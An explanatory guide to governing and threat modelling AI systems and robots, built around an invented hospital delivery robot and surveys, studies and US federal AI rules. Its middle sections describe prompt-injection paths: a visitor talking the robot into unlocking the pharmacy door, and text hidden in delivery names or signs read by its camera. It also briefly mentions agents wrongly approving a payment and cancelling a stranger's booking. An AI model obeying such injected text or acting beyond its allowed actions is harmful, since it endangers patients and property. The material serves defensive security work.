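Only 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI actions before they happen. Where people do not approve most actions first, being able to stop a system quickly matters more, because a person may not see a harmful action until after the system has taken it.

The operator on duty should be able to stop the system without asking anyone, so the table lists nobody to consult. The system owner makes sure that someone who can stop it is always reachable. Managers need to tolerate false alarms, because an operator reprimanded for halting a production line will hesitate next time. A robot's emergency stop should not depend on software that an attacker could change, as was possible on the MiR-100. Staff may also have to disconnect the robot from the network, since it can still send out video after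 it stops moving.

### Can anyone answer for a system that learns?

One objection to this division is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could foresee and control what it did, and the makers and users of a learning system may be unable to do either.

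There is also the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980 when writing about government officials. When many people each contribute a little to a decision, no single contribution seems large enough to deserve the blame. Zhu and colleagues see the same difficulty in robots, which combine parts from many suppliers. Agents make the problem worse. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a case in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment, and the logs are so fragmented that it is hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

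A person can have a duty to check, approve or stop a system without being able to predict it. Before an agent does anything surprising, people have already decided whether to deploy it, what it can access and what safeguards it has. Someone could have decided whether Andrew's agent was allowed to cancel bookings without asking, even if nobody could have foreseen that it would remove a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The less predictable a system is, the more important it is to limit its access and keep a way to stop it.

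This reply does not fully close the gap. The NCSC also holds people accountable for the consequences of an agent's operation, which is harder to justify. If the implementer, reviewer and approving official all did their work well and the agent still harmed someone in a way nobody could have expected, it is hard to see what any of them did wrong. The organisation can still compensate the victim, because a law or contract can make it pay even when nobody is at fault. Punishing an employee just because their name was in the table would mainly make others refuse the role.

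Several parties can also cause harm together when each does its assigned job. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery. Its scores go to a second system that advises on anaesthesia and a third that raises the alarm when a patient gets worse after the operation. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system, which nobody has changed, is still set up for the old scores and may now work less well.

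Even if each of the hospital's systems had a conscientious owner, nobody might be responsible for the combination. The hospital can fix this by naming one owner for the whole chain, who must be told about every update before it goes live. The same approach would work for a group of agents. The law is harder to fix. Schnurr thinks the AI Act's rule on changing a system's purpose is badly suited to an agent that drifts into high-risk work on its own, because the rule is based on the assumption that a person chose the purpose.

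### Who should own AI security?

Organisations have not settled on who is responsible for security governance. The main candidates are the security office, an AI committee and the business unit that uses the system. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports a survey in which IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter, asked 514 CISOs who was primarily accountable for AI governance, which includes more than security.

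- At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the most common answer was the CISO (26%), followed by the chief information officer (20%).
- From $1 billion to $10 billion, it was the chief information officer (38%), with the CISO at 11%.
- At $10 billion and above, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), with the chief information officer at 18% and the CISO at 7%.

Only 73 respondents worked at the largest companies, so the gap between 22% and 18% amounts to about three people. The decline in the CISO's share as companies grow is large enough to take more seriously. Depending on company size, 15% to 19% of CISOs said no single executive was accountable.

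Survey results differ on who is responsible for AI security. In Zeltser's survey, the most common answer was the CISO or central security leadership, though at fewer than half of the organisations. A report by Acuvity, an AI security company, put CISOs fourth at 14.5%, behind chief information officers at 29%, according to Security Magazine. Differences in who answered and how each survey worded the question could explain much of the gap. The results are closer on how many organisations have no clear owner. In Zeltser's survey, one in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided.

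None of these surveys shows which arrangement leads to fewer incidents, so the choice has to rest on other arguments. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that AI belongs to the CISO because security leaders combine technical depth, experience of managing risk and a view across departments. IANS has an interest in this conclusion because it sells advice to CISOs, but CISOs do usually know more about attackers than anyone else in the organisation. However, a security office that owns a system can no longer review it independently.

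A central security office can also become a bottleneck. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarises interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects, and when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking. AWS profits when customers adopt AI quickly, so it has a reason to emphasise delays. Still, when teams avoid review, their projects go unchecked and the security office knows less about what is in use.

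A committee can include legal, privacy and technical staff, and it is a good place to set policy and settle disputes. It is a poor choice for accepting a particular risk or stopping a robot, because each member can leave the decision to the others. A business unit knows what the system is for, but it may lack the expertise to anticipate an attack, and it has the strongest reason to skip the review because it benefits from the system.

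It therefore seems best for the business unit to provide the system owner, and for the security office to set the rules and provide the reviewer. The approving official can come from the business unit's senior management only if the risk stays within that unit. For example, a dean could reasonably accept the risk that someone tampers with a robot in the faculty's own classrooms. But if the same robot could give an intruder access to the whole university's student records, the decision should go to someone who is also responsible for those records.

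## How to threat model an AI system or robot

The four questions of threat modelling apply to AI systems and robots as they do to other software, but for an AI system the team has to consider attacks that older checklists leave out. For a robot, it also has to work out how each attack could harm people nearby.

In this invented example, a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines and laboratory samples. Staff tell the robot what they need, and a language model, run in the cloud by another company, turns each request into a plan. The robot calls lifts and opens doors, and its supplier maintains it over the internet.

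### Drawing the system

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element. *External entities* are people or systems outside the team's control, *processes* are programs that handle data, *data stores* keep it, and *data flows* carry it between elements.

The hospital's diagram has five external entities: the staff, other people within earshot, the cloud language model, the controller for the lifts and doors, and the supplier's engineers. It has two processes, which are the software on the robot and a robot server in the hospital. The server's three data stores hold the map and delivery schedule, the standing instructions for the model, and the logs. Seven data flows connect all this:

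1. Someone speaks to the robot, which turns the speech into text and sends it to the server over Wi-Fi.
2. The server adds the standing instructions, the map and the current deliveries, and sends everything to the language model.
3. The model returns a plan, such as "take lift B to floor 2 and open the laboratory door".
4. The server turns the plan into movement commands and sends them to the robot.
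5. The server sends lift and door requests to the building's controller.
6. The robot reports its position and status to the server, which logs them.
7. The supplier's engineers connect to the robot and the server to diagnose faults and install updates.

It is easy to forget the people within earshot of the robot. If the team includes only the intended users in its diagram, it may not think to ask what happens when a visitor talks to the robot.

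The team should also write down its assumptions, such as "only hospital devices can join this Wi-Fi network", because they determine which threats apply. If an assumption later turns out to be wrong, the team will know which threats to reconsider.

### Marking the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where control passes from one party or system to another, so whatever crosses it needs checking. The hospital team draws one boundary around the robot, one around the server and one around the lift and door controls. The model, the supplier and everyone who talks to the robot are outside all three. Each of the seven flows crosses at least one boundary.

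*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a similar design, a ground robot that gets its plans from a cloud language model. The paper treats the model as an "untrusted advisor" whose answers may be unsafe even when nobody has attacked it. The hospital should do the same and trust the plan in flow 3 no more than the speech in flow 1. But it cannot simply copy the paper's list of threats, because the paper's diagram has no supplier logging in for maintenance and its analysis leaves out attackers who start with privileged access.

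IEC 62443 applies a similar idea to a whole site, dividing it into zones joined by connections called *conduits*. A zone plan shows what else an intruder could reach from the robot's network, which the data flow diagram does not show because it covers only one system. The hospital could put its robots in one zone, the lifts and doors in another and the patient records in a third, with no conduit between the robots and the records. The lifts might need a higher level of protection than the robots, because patients in beds depend on them, so the conduit between those two zones would carry only lift and door requests. The plan should stay useful after the robots are replaced, because a hospital will probably keep its lifts for much longer than any robot.

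### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A visitor orders a delivery as if they were a nurse |
| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | Someone alters the map, and medicines go to the wrong ward |
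| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A staff member denies having sent the robot to the pharmacy |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining information one should not see | A maintenance engineer reads patients' names in the delivery records |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable to its users | Someone floods the server with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An account meant for reading logs can also change the robot's speed limit |

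Not every category applies to every element. In the standard scheme, the team checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and processes for all six categories. It checks data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. (Nagaraja and colleagues also check stores for repudiation, which makes sense for logs.) For the hospital's diagram, the standard scheme gives 5 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 52 combinations to consider. Many will reveal no threat, and others will overlap. If two flows use the same Wi-Fi network, for example, the team can analyse eavesdropping once for both.

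A team can also organise the search with STRIDE-per-interaction, which goes through the flows that cross trust boundaries and considers the elements at each end. Nagaraja and colleagues used this version. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference between the two versions in precision or productivity, so a team can use whichever it finds easier. With both versions, people found fewer repudiation and privilege threats than other kinds.

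Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed eleven security experts for *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice*. STRIDE was the most common method, used by six of the experts on systems such as vehicles and industrial plants. The researchers had not expected this, because STRIDE is about computers and does not cover what a machine does when its data is wrong. To fill this gap, several experts also analysed how the physical parts could fail.

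How a team describes a threat affects whether anyone can use the description. According to *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. For example, a team could replace "Spoofing of staff", which does none of this, with "The robot does not check who is speaking, so a visitor could get it to open the pharmacy door and could then steal medicines. The door should also require a staff badge."

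### Adding threats specific to AI

ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes four main types of attack on machine learning. Two of them, poisoning and evasion, came up earlier. In *extraction*, an attacker queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. In *inference*, the attacker uses queries to learn about the training data.

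The hospital can ignore much of this because it neither trains nor owns the language model. Evasion still matters because the robot has its own vision software.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. It is more useful to the hospital than ATLAS, because half of the risks correspond to something in the diagram:

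- **Prompt injection:** a person's words override the standing instructions (flow 1).
- **Sensitive information disclosure:** the prompt contains delivery records, and the model's provider may keep them (flow 2).
- **Improper output handling:** the server acts on the model's plan without checking it (flows 3 to 5).
- **Excessive agency:** the model can ask for any door in the building, although deliveries need only a few.
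- **Unbounded consumption:** very long or repeated requests exhaust the service or run up the bill.

The other five are supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, leaks of the system's standing instructions, misinformation, and flaws in the databases that some systems search for relevant text. OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, with risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and corrupted memory. That list applies here because the model chooses the robot's actions.

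A team that uses a threat modelling method built specifically for AI should still read the OWASP list. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on one company's system, which uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. Between them, the methods found threats in four of the ten OWASP categories. One category did not apply, and none of the methods found anything in the other five: supply chain weaknesses, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks and misinformation. One method also missed prompt injection.

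The researchers looked at only one system and used their own judgement to match threats to categories. The gaps are still worrying for anyone with a robot, because improper output handling and excessive agency allow a bad answer from a model to move the robot.

The catalogues have gaps too. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats from research papers, a database of AI incidents and ATLAS, and found several that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces. A language model did much of the collecting, so individual entries may be wrong, but probably no catalogue keeps up with a field that changes this quickly.

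### Following a threat to its physical effect

When threat modelling a robot, a team has to trace an attack through to the physical movement it causes or prevents, whereas with an ordinary application it can often stop at "an attacker changes the plan".

Suppose a visitor tells the hospital robot that the pharmacist has asked for the pharmacy door to be opened. The robot turns this into text and sends it to the server, which adds the standing instructions and passes everything to the model. The model accepts the claim as true and returns a plan that includes opening the door. Because the plan is correctly formatted, the server forwards the request to the building's controller, which trusts the server and unlocks the door.

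Every part worked as designed. Nagaraja and colleagues traced a very similar path in their robot, from a malicious instruction to a dangerous movement, and concluded that no component between the user and the robot independently checked whether the plan was safe. They did not test this on a physical robot, but they cite published experiments in which other researchers used crafted instructions to make real robots do harmful things. They add that an injected instruction can continue to have an effect after the attacker leaves. If the hospital's server saved old requests and added them to later prompts, the visitor's words could affect deliveries the next day.

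#### Attack trees

An attack tree helps a team decide where to break a chain like this. The attacker's goal is at the top, with the steps that lead to it below. The defender has to block every step joined by "or", because each is an alternative, but only one of the steps joined by "and", because the attacker needs them all.

For the pharmacy door, three steps are joined by "and":

- A malicious request reaches the model, because someone says it to the robot *or* hides it in text that the server adds to the prompt, such as the name of a delivery.
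- The model includes the door in its plan.
- The server passes on the request without checking it.

The hospital cannot reliably block the first step, because the robot has to listen to people. The second step depends on a model that the hospital does not control. The third step depends on ordinary software, which a programmer can change and test, so the hospital should put its main protection there.

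Drawing an attack tree takes time, so it is probably worth doing only for the few threats that could cause the most harm. One of Jamil and colleagues' eleven experts used attack trees and valued them for covering all of an attacker's ways in. Scandariato and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than by writing stories about how someone might misuse the system. But the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct.

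### Rating the threats

The table lists six threats to the hospital robot. Likelihood runs from 1 (very unlikely within a year) to 5 (almost certain), and severity from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a danger to life). The robot and the scores are invented, but a real team's scores would also rely largely on judgement.

| Threat | Likelihood before | Severity before | Likelihood after | Severity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
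| 1. A visitor talks the robot into opening the pharmacy door | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. The model, by mistake or through an attack, sends the robot too fast down a crowded corridor | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3. An attacker takes over the supplier's maintenance account and changes the robot's software | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4. Someone on the Wi-Fi network sends the robot false movement commands | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
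| 5. An attack or fault cuts off the cloud model, and the robot stops in a lift | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6. The robot overhears staff discussing a patient and sends their words to the model's provider | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Protections can reduce either score. The likelihood of threat 2 stays at 3 because the hospital cannot stop the model from producing bad plans. The threat's severity falls because the robot will now limit its own speed and stop for people, whatever plan the model produces.

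The scores also depend on each other. Someone who can change the robot's software can remove the speed limit, so the improved scores for threats 2 and 4 hold only if nobody carries out threat 3. The MiR-100 factory robot had the same weakness. The hospital could ask for a safety controller that engineers can change only on site, with a physical key. In this example the supplier cannot offer one yet, so threat 3 keeps its severity of 5 and the approving official must decide whether to accept that risk.

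#### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

Many organisations multiply each threat's likelihood by its severity and deal with the highest scores first. After protections, the stopped lift scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the hijacked maintenance account scores 1 × 5 = 5. The hospital would therefore deal with the stopped lift first, even though the hijacked account is the only threat left in the table that could kill someone.

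The mistake is to treat ranks as amounts. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose that each step up in severity really means ten times as much harm, so that a 1 stands for 1 unit and a 5 for 10,000. Suppose also that likelihoods of 1, 2 and 4 mean yearly chances of 1%, 3% and 30%. The expected harm per year is then:

- Maintenance account: 1% × 10,000 = 100 units
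- Pharmacy door: 3% × 1,000 = 30 units
- Stopped lift: 30% × 10 = 3 units

The maintenance account is now more than thirty times as serious as the lift, although its product was lower. The pharmacy door and the lift both had a product of 8, but one is now ten times as serious as the other. Different assumptions would give different ratios, and you can't tell from the products which assumptions are right.

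Likelihood is also harder to estimate when the cause is a person. Unlike the chance that a lift motor fails, which changes slowly, the chance of an attack can jump overnight if someone publishes the password.

It is safer to keep the two scores separate and look at severity first. The hospital could send every threat that still has a severity of 5 to the approving official, however unlikely it seems. A team with real data can estimate frequencies and losses directly. Some of the experts in Jamil and colleagues' study did this with a method called FAIR, while three organisations had their own scoring methods. One used a formula based on the criticality of the threat and the revenue the system brought in, which would be unsuitable for ranking dangers to patients.

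### Turning threats into requirements

Each threat that the hospital decides to reduce needs a requirement, an owner and a test, because a threat model has no effect until someone has to act on it. In a real document, the owner would be a named person.

| Threat | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pharmacy door | The server requests a restricted door only for an approved delivery and after a staff member shows a badge | Head of the hospital's robot software team | Give the server a plan that includes the door, without a badge, and check that it sends no request |
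| 2. Unsafe plan | The robot limits its own speed and stops for people | Supplier's product manager | Command full speed towards a dummy |
| 3. Maintenance account | Engineers can connect only during sessions that the hospital opens, and need a second login factor | Hospital network manager | Try to connect outside a session |
| 4. False commands | The robot rejects commands that are old or lack a valid digital signature | Supplier's product manager | Record a genuine command and send it again later |
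| 5. Stopped in lift | If the robot loses the model, it leaves the lift and parks, and staff can order deliveries on its touchscreen | Hospital logistics manager | Disconnect the model during a delivery |
| 6. Overheard conversation | The microphone works only while someone holds down a button | Supplier's product manager | Talk beside the robot without pressing the button, and inspect what the server receives |

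The supplier's product manager does not work for the hospital, so those requirements need to be in the purchase contract.

The test for the pharmacy door leaves out the language model. The tester gives the bad plan directly to the server to check that the door stays shut even if the model produces such a plan. Even if the robot refused fifty differently worded requests to open the door, a fifty-first might work, and the supplier could replace the model the following week.

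Nagaraja and colleagues found a repudiation threat at every boundary crossing in their robot, but none of the hospital's six threats is of this kind. The robot's repudiation threats all arose because no component kept logs that an intruder could not alter. The hospital can deal with such threats by also requiring a protected record of every request, plan and command. Without it, investigators might be unable to tell whether a collision began with a nurse's request, the model's plan or a false command.

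### How many threats do people find?

It is hard to tell from a threat model's list of threats which ones are missing. Scandariato and colleagues tried to measure these omissions in a 2015 study. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams used STRIDE on the design of an online newspaper system. Two of the researchers then compared the teams' results with the threats in Microsoft's catalogue that applied to the system.

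The average team spent 25 hours on the task. It found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. About 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but on average teams found only 36% of the threats that applied.

In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system that already had some security features. They found 0.5 threats per hour. Of the threats they reported, 76% were correct, and they found 31% of the threats that applied to the system.

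Experts might do considerably better than these students, although the students had more training in threat modelling than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. The measure of omissions was also strict, because it counted every threat in the catalogue that the students left out, even if an experienced analyst would have considered it too minor to mention. But the students did not find the method difficult and seemed unaware of how much they had overlooked. A hospital team using STRIDE for the first time could easily make the same mistake.

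The teams' results also varied widely. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The researchers checked the two categories with the most omissions for threats that every team missed, but found no pattern. These results suggest that a hospital would find more threats by having two groups work separately and combining their lists than by giving one group twice as long.

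The exercise seemed to help the students think. The four teams in the third year wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they specified strong passwords, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. Four teams are too few to prove much, and any second attempt would probably bring some improvement.

#### Telling real threats from false ones

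A team also has to check its list of threats, and the usual diagrams may help less than people expect. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students lists that mixed real threats with invented ones. Adding a data flow diagram did not help students tell them apart when they already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The students still thought the data flow diagram was useful. The experiment only tested checking, so a diagram may still help people find threats.

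In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) also tested advice from a language model. They ran a pilot with 41 students to prepare for a planned experiment with practitioners. Each student judged ten real threats and ten false ones.

| Help given | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
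| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Across both kinds of threat, students with no help judged 14.3 of the 20 correctly, and students with only the language model did about the same, at 14.7. Those with both aids judged 10.7 correctly, barely more than the 10 expected from guessing. The groups had only about ten students each, so the differences may be partly luck. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. However, every student with access to the model accepted its first answer, and that behaviour may have changed less than the models have.

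#### The role of expertise

Professionals have no reliable way to tell whether a threat model is complete either. Most of the experts in Jamil and colleagues' interviews said that a threat model's quality depends on the skill and thoroughness of whoever writes it. One said it depends on "the expert, nothing else". A few used checklists or asked colleagues to review their work. Managers sometimes asked more than one expert for a threat model, especially after someone had hacked the system.

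Expertise in one field did not transfer well to another. Experts from office computing said they knew too little about physical components, and those who moved between mining, transport and electricity grids found they could not know the threats in all of them. A hospital should therefore include someone who understands lifts in its threat modelling, even if its security reviewer is excellent.

### Threat models written by AI

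Language models can produce a long list of threats in minutes, and tests in 2025 and 2026 disagree about how good the lists are.

The most favourable result for an AI tool comes from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave descriptions and diagrams of two practice applications, containing 70 deliberate security flaws in total, to their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. At its best settings, the AI tool described threats that covered 65 of the flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. The AI tool covered all ten flaws in one application's AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool covered none of them.

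This is a better test than comparing a list with one expert's opinion, because the flaws are real. But the figure of 65 combines two runs of the AI tool on the larger application. Given only the diagram, the tool covered 46 of that application's 63 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 35. The researchers also did not count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5's training data may also have included information about the applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce the risk that this helped the model.

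*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly by comparison and were worst at finding the threats that experts had found.

The two results may be compatible. Practice applications contain well-known kinds of flaws that appear many times in a language model's training data, while an expert's most valuable findings tend to depend on details specific to one system. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

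Some of the errors language models make in threat modelling have more to do with reliability than with knowledge. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested how well language models assign threats to STRIDE categories. Some answers used nonexistent categories, cited invented references, or gave a label that their explanation contradicted. The paper advises against trusting the tested models to do threat modelling on their own, even those with reasonable accuracy scores.

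AI can also check the results, but agreement between models does not prove that they are right. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system that writes attack trees, which a panel of language models then graded. A second judge, built on a different family of models, came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the judgements. This shows that the grading is consistent, but *ThreatForest* acknowledges that two models can share a blind spot and that the system can invent attack steps that do not apply.

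At the hospital, it makes sense for people to write their own list first, then ask a language model what they missed, and then check each suggestion against the diagram. If they started with the model's list, they might accept whatever came first, as Mbaka and Tuma's students did.

### Where the method breaks down

Threat modelling assumes that the team knows what each part of a system does, but the team does not know this about a language model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) points out that language models have no built-in understanding of distances, sensor data or physical forces, so a plan that reads well can still be dangerous. The hospital cannot list every request the model might generate.

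The team can assume that the model might return any plan, and limit what the server will carry out. This works well for single actions, such as opening the pharmacy door, but less well for combinations. Because the robot is allowed to call lifts and to wait, the model could call every lift in the building and hold them all without breaking a rule. The team could limit the robot to one lift at a time, but only if somebody thought of the problem.

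Diagrams also go out of date. A year later, the supplier might release an update that lets the robot describe what its camera sees and adds the description to the prompt, so that staff can say "take this to the nurse over there". A printed sign on the wall can now carry instructions to the model. Nagaraja and colleagues traced this path in their design, from text in front of a camera to the prompt and then to a movement. The hospital's threat model would not include this path, because the diagram has no flow from the camera to the model.

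Eight of the eleven experts in Jamil and colleagues' study had some way of updating threat models when systems changed, but some did so only as a formality, to move a system to its next stage. The hospital would catch the camera update if it redrew the diagram whenever data started to cross a trust boundary in a new way. However, it would need to know what each update does, and the supplier may not explain.

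This is part of a wider problem with suppliers. One expert said that carmakers cannot keep their threat models up to date because they do not know all the threats in the parts they buy. A cloud language model is even harder to examine. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a model that gets information from an outside service while preparing its answer. An attacker could plant instructions in that service, and the robot's owner would see only the finished plan, with no record that the model had consulted anything.

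The hospital can still put the unknown part on the diagram and write down its assumptions, for example that the model cannot look things up on the internet. It should then ask the supplier to confirm them in the contract. If the supplier refuses to confirm that one, the team should assume the model can look things up and rate the threat accordingly.

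## From registration to approval

An approval process starts with a register, a list of every AI system and robot that the organisation uses or plans to use, including pilots. The hospital's threat model protects people only if someone has to read it before the robot starts work, and the people who can require that need to know about the robot.

### What a register records

The US government keeps one of the largest public registers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, requires most of them to list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has 23 possible fields for each use, including the supplier, the problem the AI is meant to solve, whether it involves personal data, and whether it has an authorisation to operate, the government's formal security approval. Nine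 more fields, covering matters such as testing, independent review and monitoring, apply to riskier uses already in operation. Agencies must list a use while they are still developing or buying it, when the design is easier to change in response to a review.

OMB's form has no fields for some facts that a security team would need: which other systems the AI can act on, who can give it text, who can stop it and when its approval ends. It has a field for an email address, but the address does not have to belong to anyone accountable for the system.

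For twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings and sorting email, an agency only has to certify that it uses AI for them, unless a particular use is risky enough to need its own entry. Most organisations need something similar, or their registers will fill with ordinary software such as word processors. But OMB defines the listed uses by purpose, and they include managing security controls and booking travel accommodation. An assistant that suggests a hotel and an agent that can pay for one would both qualify, although a mistake by the agent could cost much more.

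A growing register doesn't necessarily mean growing use. Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69% because it uses a higher count for 2024. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the agency had changed what it reported without greatly changing what it did (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). By Brookings' count, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase.

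### What to withhold from unregistered systems

Some people will not know they have to register a system, and others will not bother. Registration works better if an unregistered system cannot get something it needs.

The finance office can refuse to pay for AI software or a robot that has no registration number. This check catches unregistered systems early enough to put security requirements in the contract. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes the separate OMB memo on buying AI that applies to US agencies. A purchasing check misses free tools, software that staff write themselves, and AI features added by updates to products the organisation has already bought.

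The network team can refuse to connect unregistered devices, or put them on a guest network that reaches only the internet. If the network staff in Tallinn had required a registration number before connecting the attendance robot, the people who ran the vulnerability scans could have found the robot in the register. This check doesn't cover an agent in a supplier's cloud or a robot with its own mobile connection.

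Credentials are probably the most useful thing to withhold from agents, because an agent without an account or access key can do little inside the organisation's systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, protect poorly or share among several agents. The security office can issue each registered agent its own key, limit the key to the approved tools, and make it expire on the same day as the approval, so the agent loses access even if everyone has forgotten the date. An employee can still bypass this control by lending an agent their own login, and the logs will then show the agent's actions as the employee's.

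People will look for ways around all three checks if registration is slow. The organisation will probably find more systems with a ten-minute form that gives people a registration number straight away than with a form of forty questions. It can ask the other questions once it knows how risky the system is.

### Choosing the depth of review

Since a full review does not pay for itself on every system, an organisation can sort systems into risk tiers by rating five factors.

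| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can reach | Public or routine | Personal or confidential | Health, biometric or payment data, or passwords |
| Power to act | Produces text or advice | Takes a few fixed actions, or asks a person first | Chooses among many actions and carries them out alone |
| Physical reach | None | Could cause a minor injury | Could seriously injure someone |
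| Untrusted input | Only from staff | From known outsiders, such as students or suppliers | From anyone, including passers-by and web pages |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo a mistake in minutes | Undoing it takes days or costs money | Nobody can undo it |

The ratings lead to one of three routes:

- **Short route:** no factor is high, and at most one is medium.
- **Full review:** physical reach is high, or any two factors are high.
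- **Standard review:** everything else.

A tool that drafts press releases from public material takes the short route. The attendance robot gets a standard review because it handles ID cards and face data, but it can do little else and staff can correct a wrong record. Andrew's gym-booking agent gets a full review because it chooses its own actions and reads whatever is on a website, even if whoever rates it thinks bookings are easy to undo.

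The rule is based on two high ratings because factors are often dangerous in combination. For example, an attacker can get in through untrusted input and then misuse the system's power to act. Adding up points would be worse, because a robot that can kill someone could get a low total if it holds no personal data. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and an organisation should test them on systems it knows well before relying on them.

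The implementer can do the rating, but the security reviewer should confirm it, because a low rating saves the implementer work. A team can legitimately get a lower tier by limiting what the system can do. For example, if an agent has to ask a person before each action, its power to act drops to medium.

For the short route, the approving official can accept the risk for the whole class in advance if each system has a named owner and uses standard settings. The reviewer can check each month whether the ratings in a few entries were accurate.

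### The US test for high-impact AI

Federal agencies use only two tiers. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), AI is *high-impact* if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memo lists 15 categories that are presumed high-impact, including robot movements that could seriously injure people, so the delivery robot would start in the higher tier if a Veterans Affairs hospital bought it.

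Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and must sign. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system and train its operators. Agencies that had not put these practices in place for a system by April 3, 2026, had to stop using it.

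Agencies have been slow to show that they comply. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. People outside an agency can't tell whether it skipped the work or did it and left the field blank.

Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and they have wide latitude in interpreting the words "principal basis". Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that were no longer in the riskier tier, including machine learning tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency justified the change by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

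FedScoop found 110 uses that agencies had decided were not high-impact, even though they fell into one of the 15 categories. Some agencies removed the label around the April deadline. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

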